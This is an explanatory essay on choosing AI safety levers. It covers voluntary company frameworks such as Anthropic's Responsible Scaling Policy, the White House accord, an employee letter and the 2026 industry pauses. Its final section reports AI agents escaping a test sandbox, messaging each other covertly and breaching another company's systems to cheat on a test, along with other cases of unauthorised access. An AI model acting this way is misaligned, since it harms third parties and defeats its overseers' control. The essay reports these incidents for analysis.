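# Near-term levers for AI safety: what laws, company rules, elections, testing and training have achieved, and how to choose among them

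## What a near-term lever is and how its return is judged

A near-term lever for AI safety is an action that a person or organisation can take now that could change, within a few years, how safely companies build advanced AI or people use it. Examples include campaigning for a law, pressing a company to adopt a rule, paying for election advertising, testing a model for dangerous abilities and training new researchers. These all draw on a limited supply of money and working years but have little else in common. For instance, a law binds every company it covers but may never pass, while a training course nearly always produces graduates, though their effect on the danger is hard to see. Choosing between levers therefore requires a common measure, usually the return, which is the reduction in risk from an extra dollar or an extra year of work.

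### Who acts, and against what

Donors can move money quickly but depend on others to turn it into results. Campaigners try to win over voters and lawmakers, and officials write and enforce the rules. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*. Staff at AI companies know the systems from the inside and can object or organise. In one statement, about 1,337 employees asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Researchers devise tests and safer training methods, but their work reduces risk only when a government or a company adopts it, as Michael Dickens notes in a review of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

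These people want to prevent different harms. The Institute for Law & AI sorts the harms that lawmakers worry about into six groups: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. People who work on AI safety in the narrower sense care mainly about catastrophes. They fear that AI could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that a powerful system could act against its makers' intent, which they call misalignment. The difference matters when counting victories. Journalists have called both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI legislation, but the Colorado law deals with bias in automated decisions, and only SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. The kind of harm also affects the choice of remedy, because a court can compensate the victim of a biased loan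 decision, but an irreversible harm calls for prevention.

"Near-term" here means within a few years, because many in the field think the opportunity to act may close. Dickens's review cites forecasts that give a 25 to 75 percent chance of transformative AI (AI able to change society radically) within five to ten years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes some measures, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions, as feasible only before AI progress accelerates sharply.

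Others hope to lengthen the period itself. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Deliberate slowing of this kind is called "pacing". The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* lists better security around biological laboratories and better alignment among the possible uses of the extra time.

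### Who disputes the aim

Some critics think the risks are overstated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that organisations make a system prove itself in minor tasks before letting it make consequential decisions, and that a system that took its orders too literally would fail in those early tasks. If a robot sent to get paperclips broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor also see less reason for haste. In slides based on the joint work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that neither of them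 regards the technology as trivial. They favour resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and recover.

In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes several claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can control it well enough without aligning it. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI's models evaded the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. This bears on the argument from early trials because it shows that a trial can itself do damage, although damage on that scale is far from a catastrophe and leaves the larger question open.

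The disagreement affects some levers much more than others. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They oppose licences, export controls and other limits on who may obtain powerful AI, because such limits concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed if a single safeguard fails.

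In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that the danger may be large and weighs it against the deaths that would occur while we wait. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In a simple example, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 percent. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is better in many cases, but typically for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

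The result depends on whose interests are counted. Bostrom's calculation covers only people who already exist, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not endorse that standpoint all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Dickens counters that if future generations matter about as much as the present one, the risk of extinction far outweighs the harm of a few decades' delay. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the harm of waiting counts only against levers that slow AI down, and not against a better safety test that causes no delay.

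Other objections are economic. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, wants light-touch rules that do not sacrifice innovation. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reports that critics of regulation share this concern and also worry about competition and China. Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many people hold their safety views sincerely, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. His point is a reason to look closely at who drafts a rule, but it has little bearing on whether the risk exists.

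### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes often start by judging each problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed this test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains the test in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources. A problem is more neglected when less money and work already go into it.

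Written as ratios, the parts multiply:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The intermediate terms cancel. The last ratio on the left shows why neglect counts in a problem's favour. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and, 80,000 Hours estimates, under $100 million on tackling factory farming, so an extra dollar increases the work on factory farming by a percentage over 1,000 times larger. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, if two problems are similar in scale and one already receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder.

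The test has known weaknesses. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones (malaria scores better than global health, which includes it), so a motivated analyst can raise a score by defining the problem more narrowly. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglect too much weight, and 80,000 Hours itself accepts that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. According to *Evaluation Frameworks*, people ultimately want to know the true marginal impact of their efforts, and the test is a stand-in for that.

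It is also a test for comparing problems. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes a second step, comparing particular actions within the chosen problem, since a promising cause can contain many ineffective projects. Someone who has already settled on AI safety is at that second step. The overall scale of the problem is the same for every lever, so the choice depends on what each lever can do, how soon and for how long.

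### From problems to levers

The marginal return is what the next dollar or the next person achieves, which can differ greatly from the average so far. Malaria Consortium, a health charity, first sends treatments to places where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest, so later donations save fewer lives than earlier ones. A training programme with an excellent record may likewise do little good with another million dollars if it has already taken the best applicants.

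An action's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the action. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with Scared Straight, a US programme that took young offenders into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, but similar young people who stayed out of the programme improved more, so it had probably increased crime. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent on it caused more than $200 of harm. Researchers could discover this because they had a comparison group. There is no such group for a campaign to influence an AI bill in California, so estimates of what the campaign achieved rest largely on judgement.

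Scared Straight also backfired, meaning that it made matters worse. Dickens thinks that much past advocacy about AI backfired because talk of AI's importance encouraged people to build it. Regulation might also slow careful developers while reckless ones carry on, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Dickens is more optimistic about public protest. He reads the research as showing that peaceful protests increased support, though he found some evidence that violent ones reduced it. He admits that people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and that he does not understand why.

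Lead time is the time between starting an action and its first effect on how companies build AI or how people use it. For a law, this includes any delay between passage and taking effect. Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024 and then postponed its provisions until at least June 2026. Research can take far longer. Dickens would ideally spend 10 to 20 years developing AI policy as a field before campaigning for whatever experts agreed on, but he expects that would probably be too late.

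"Too late" means past the deadline after which a lever can no longer affect the outcome, for instance because AI systems or their owners have become too powerful to constrain. Nobody knows when this deadline is, and people who expect slow change may deny that there is one. But anyone who compares a quick lever with a slow one assumes some deadline, even if they don't think about it.

Durability is the chance that a change stays in force. A Biden administration executive order provided for reporting on large computing clusters, and the Trump administration repealed it. Companies can edit their own safety policies when a promise becomes inconvenient. Laws are harder to undo, but legislators can amend them to be weaker or stronger, which Dickens counts partly as an advantage. For example, the first US environmental protections were weak, and later ones strengthened them. In a brief look at historical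 cases, he found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not, though there were examples both ways.

### The formula and an example

These terms combine into one formula:

expected return = (added chance of success × chance it lasts × risk removed if it does − expected harm) ÷ cost

The benefit counts only if the lever takes effect before the deadline. The chances multiply because each is a condition for the next, and a law that fails or disappears removes no risk. "Expected" means that a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem is worth as much as solving a tenth of it for certain, so a new law that is unlikely to pass can compete with a safe but small project. 80,000 Hours defends such bets by arguing that research and advocacy have been among the most powerful ways to make a difference, even though nobody could measure their effects in advance.

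All the numbers in this example are invented. Two levers cost $2 million each, the deadline is two years away, and neither does any harm. Risk is measured in the same arbitrary units for both.

Lever A is a campaign that raises a law's chance of passing by 4 percentage points. If the law passes, it takes effect after 18 months, which is within the deadline, and has a 60 percent chance of lasting. If it lasts, it removes 1 unit of risk. The expected gain is 0.04 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.024 units.

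Lever B is a training course. It adds ten researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. Together they remove 0.01 units of risk a year, starting at the end of the first year. That leaves one working year before the deadline, so the gain is 0.01 units.

A returns 0.012 units of risk reduction per million dollars, and B returns 0.005. The comparison counts the law's full unit as soon as the law is in force, while the researchers' contribution grows each year, so a later deadline would help B.

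The ranking is fragile. The two levers would tie if the law's chance of lasting fell from 60 to 25 percent, or if the campaign carried an expected harm of 0.014 units, for example through a small chance of provoking a much worse law. A delay of seven months would push the law past the deadline and reduce A's gain to zero. The counterfactual is the easiest input to get wrong. A campaigner who claims all the credit after the law passes enters 1 instead of 0.04 and gets 0.6 units, 25 times the correct figure. The course's gain also depends on the counterfactual, and is zero if all ten graduates would have become safety researchers anyway.

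Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of reasoning for AI policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that insurers can estimate the odds of a car accident from many past accidents, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record or precise model. Forecasters rely instead on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be unclear whether a policy would help or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions prove wrong.

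The objection is strongest against the term for risk removed. Comparing two levers in the same units avoids the need to know how large the total danger is, but someone must still guess how much more a law would remove than ten researchers. Cost and lead time are matters of record once a lever has run its course, and the fate of past laws and policies gives some guide to durability. 80,000 Hours likewise advises against putting weight on its absolute scores and uses them for relative comparisons. Past cases can therefore narrow several of the guesses in the formula, if each case faces the same questions:

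- How much money and working time did the action take?
- How long did it take to have its first effect on how companies build AI or how people use it?
- What changed that an outsider can observe?
- How much of that would have happened anyway?
- How easily could a company, a court or a government undo it?
- What harm did it do, or might it still do?

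## Companies' voluntary safety policies

A company can usually change its own rules faster than a legislature can pass a law, so company policy is an obvious first lever. The standard form is a safety framework, in which a company publishes which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the RSP and dropped the policy's best-known promise.

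### How a framework works

The RSP began as a list of if-then promises, under which Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model could do some specified dangerous thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewrite, presents this format as a way to deal with new risks that may emerge very quickly after a company has written its policy.

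Chemical and biological weapons are the best-developed example. The process starts with a capability threshold, in this case roughly the point where a model could seriously help people with modest resources and expertise make such a weapon. Anthropic's staff then test new models against the threshold, and they have to draw out everything a model can do, for example by letting it reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts. A careless test makes a model look safer than it is.

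A model that reaches the threshold needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes four planned layers against misuse. First, the company controls access by vetting customers who have a good reason for looser filters before they can get them. Second, classifiers (programs that recognise dangerous content) scan prompts and answers while the model is still writing. Third, slower monitoring reviews the conversations, and may use a cheap model to pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Fourth, staff look for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and patch them. Separate security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of these filters.

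Anthropic itself makes the decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. An outside party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. In some cases Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors, must approve the report that makes this argument.

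Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months after it published the first RSP. The company says the policy led it to build better classifiers and that the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

Testing has been the weakest step. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies end. The company applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty was a poor argument for persuading others to do the same.

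### From one company to an industry

In July 2023, shortly before the RSP, the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and more companies joined that September. The commitments covered matters such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Unlike the later RSP, they set no thresholds at which a test result would require a particular response.

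OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with a framework. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish one.

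Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged other companies to follow, and Williams and Freund agree that many modelled their frameworks on it. But governments were pressing the same companies at the same time, and the Seoul summit set them a deadline. It seems fair to credit Anthropic with the frameworks' format and some of the speed with which companies adopted them. Nobody can say whether the other 11 companies would have written something comparable under government pressure alone.

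### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had described its old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that language. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below set thresholds.

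The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund found this clause in a footnote.

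Version 3.0 divides the old promises into two groups. Anthropic will keep some safeguards, including the existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. The more demanding measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic will adopt them only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. They include a security standard meant to stop governments from stealing model weights.

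The rewrite also changed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Version 3.0 of the policy followed two weeks later. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic no longer has to produce the case when a model reaches it.

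In place of the pledge to pause, Anthropic promised to be more open. Every three to six months it now publishes a Risk Report, which covers its released models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. It also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

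### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will take the lead. Anthropic adds that a single company may be unable to put some of the stronger safeguards in place. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would have stepped in by the time models became this powerful, but governments moved slowly.

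The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who devised the test of scale, tractability and neglectedness, led the work on version 3.0. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself irrevocably.

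The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument that a model is safe enough, but it also decides whether the argument is good. Mowshowitz considers it a bad sign that the company cannot name any red lines.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the pledge, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its models added. Or it could admit that it would probably not pause, and explain why. They prefer the third, since they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible warning, and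 that a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release will not cause the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The RSP did not require it to do either. This complicates the criticism, because it shows that a company may pause without having promised to. Without a promise, however, the company alone chooses when to stop and when to start again.

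### Checking conduct against promises

In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses from its safety policy's first year. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin for further growth that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. In response to the late tests, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its failings, but few regulators would let a company double the time allowed because it had missed a deadline.

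In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the 2023 promises into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. Because the researchers counted only public evidence, a company that scored zero may still protect its weights well, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

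The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, provides a second check. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on public information and their answers to a questionnaire. The institute told companies that it had kept the previous edition's questions to allow comparison over time and planned to publish their answers in full (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

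The frameworks themselves also score poorly. In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 52 percent, so companies could improve their frameworks by copying rivals but would still fall well short of the assessors' standard.

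All three assessments predate version 3.0, and they measure what companies write and disclose much better than what companies do when a safeguard delays a profitable model. Still, all three found wide differences among companies that had signed or published much the same kind of promise.

### The White House accord

The US government returned to voluntary promises in 2026. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that the administration now uses for all AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the single page in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

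- Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team to make sure that these controls work and to fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

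*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The accord also leaves the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, and that the signatories will instead meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the audit, and still claim to have complied. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone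 can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

Regular meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that setting standards together may raise similar concerns. If, as Anthropic argues, the strongest safeguards only make sense when every company adopts them, the companies need a lawful way to agree on them.

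The administration has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials formed in October who must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the group had adopted its charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group had also told AI companies to report incidents.

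Officials met the six signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance.

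None of these dates had arrived by early December, so the accord had not yet visibly changed how anyone built AI. Much of it was not new. Many developers already had internal safety teams, and an outside party already reviewed Anthropic's procedures every year. The accord might change more at Meta and SpaceX, since Meta and xAI were among the companies that received a D from the Future of Life Institute. A company that missed the dates would not break any law.

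### How much a norm is worth

The strongest argument for voluntary norms is that companies can adopt them quickly and easily. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to publish the RSP, and other companies began imitating it within months. Lawmakers could then copy a format that companies had already tried, and companies that had promised something similar found it harder to call the idea unworkable. A voluntary policy may therefore be worth writing even if it only provides a draft for a good law.

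In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also describes how a norm spreads between companies without government action, which he calls a "race to the top" (Amodei, 2026). When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is an interested party and gives no figures, but his account suggests that sought-after engineers can promote responsible practices with little effort, by emailing the companies they turn down to explain why.

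Mowshowitz likes the idea that one company's safety practices can lead others to improve theirs, but he doubts the strategy around it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he observes that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standard of safety far too low, so he thinks the gain in safety does not justify the race to superintelligence. Amodei himself accepts that a company can influence others' safety practices without being in the lead, though less strongly, which weakens the claim that a careful company has to stay at the front.

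The other charge is safety-washing, or using weak measures to look responsible. The low scores and the history of the pledge to pause give it some support. Many people believed that the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for failing to correct them. But the ASL-3 safeguards are real and took considerable effort, and Anthropic has kept them. Motives are difficult to prove, so it is more useful to ask whether a promise has ever made a company do something expensive that it would otherwise have avoided. For the classifiers, the answer is probably yes, at least in part. For the pledge to pause, we can't tell, because Anthropic withdrew it before it applied.

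In the formula for expected return, multiplying the average durability of voluntary promises by their average benefit will overrate them, because the promises that would remove the most risk also tend to be the hardest to keep while rivals carry on. ASL-3 survived because one company could sustain it alone, whereas the stricter security standard was too demanding for that and became a recommendation.

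Frequent revisions are further evidence of this. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some changes tightened the policy, such as version 3.2, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. Others narrowed it. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. No court or legislature had a say in either change.

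Norms could do harm if they replaced laws. Crowell & Moring see the accord as a turn towards "self-policing" as calls for regulation mount, although Congress is still considering a bill with many of the same elements. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for binding rules, because only such rules can solve a problem of competition. Amodei moved in that direction in November 2026, when he called for a law with compulsory audits and limits on the pace of development. Where laws already require a framework, Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and remains free to revise the RSP.

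## The Hugging Face attack, the employee letter and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's pause, announced on 30 November 2026, was the latest in a series of events that began in July, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some of their training, and more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Few laws pass that quickly, so these events give some idea of how much an incident, and employees who speak up after it, can change within months.

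### The attack and its disclosure

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) attacked it between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It left out many of the safeguards in its public products to see the models' full abilities.

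According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the sandbox, found a way to leave each other messages and began working together. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

They did this to cheat on the test, which contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the right answer, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The attack did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that the others were doing something unethical and refused to join in.

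Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, carried out an independent investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI could have stopped the attack earlier. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and one of the company's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the earlier activity was. They fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version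 would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though that version may be better than the one it had in July.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

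### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A list of signatories copied that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached about 1,337.

The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories' only request was therefore that the US government support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not mention Hugging Face or ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause, only the option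 of one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The employee letter had support from management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

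Support also varied between companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. Senior researchers signed more often than their colleagues.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the statement plays down the danger. He argues that a phrase such as "emerging risks" lets readers think of security breaches when some signatories mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but defends it, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. The ambiguity also means that a government could satisfy the request by doing very little.

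### The pauses and what followed

OpenAI says it stopped some work immediately after the incident. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a broader pause. The newsletter mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, pointed out that OpenAI had delayed releases before, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, but had never unilaterally paused training over safety.

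On 30 July Anthropic reported that its own Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after someone misconfigured an outside test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents and the company's response.

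Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. This training can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs of its most capable models that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with a case-by-case restart |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
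| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some parts still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

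The pauses were narrow and short. Other research continued, and OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. But some of the company's changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing at roughly 20 percent of that used by the monitored work. This is a considerable ongoing use of computing, and no law requires OpenAI to continue the monitoring.

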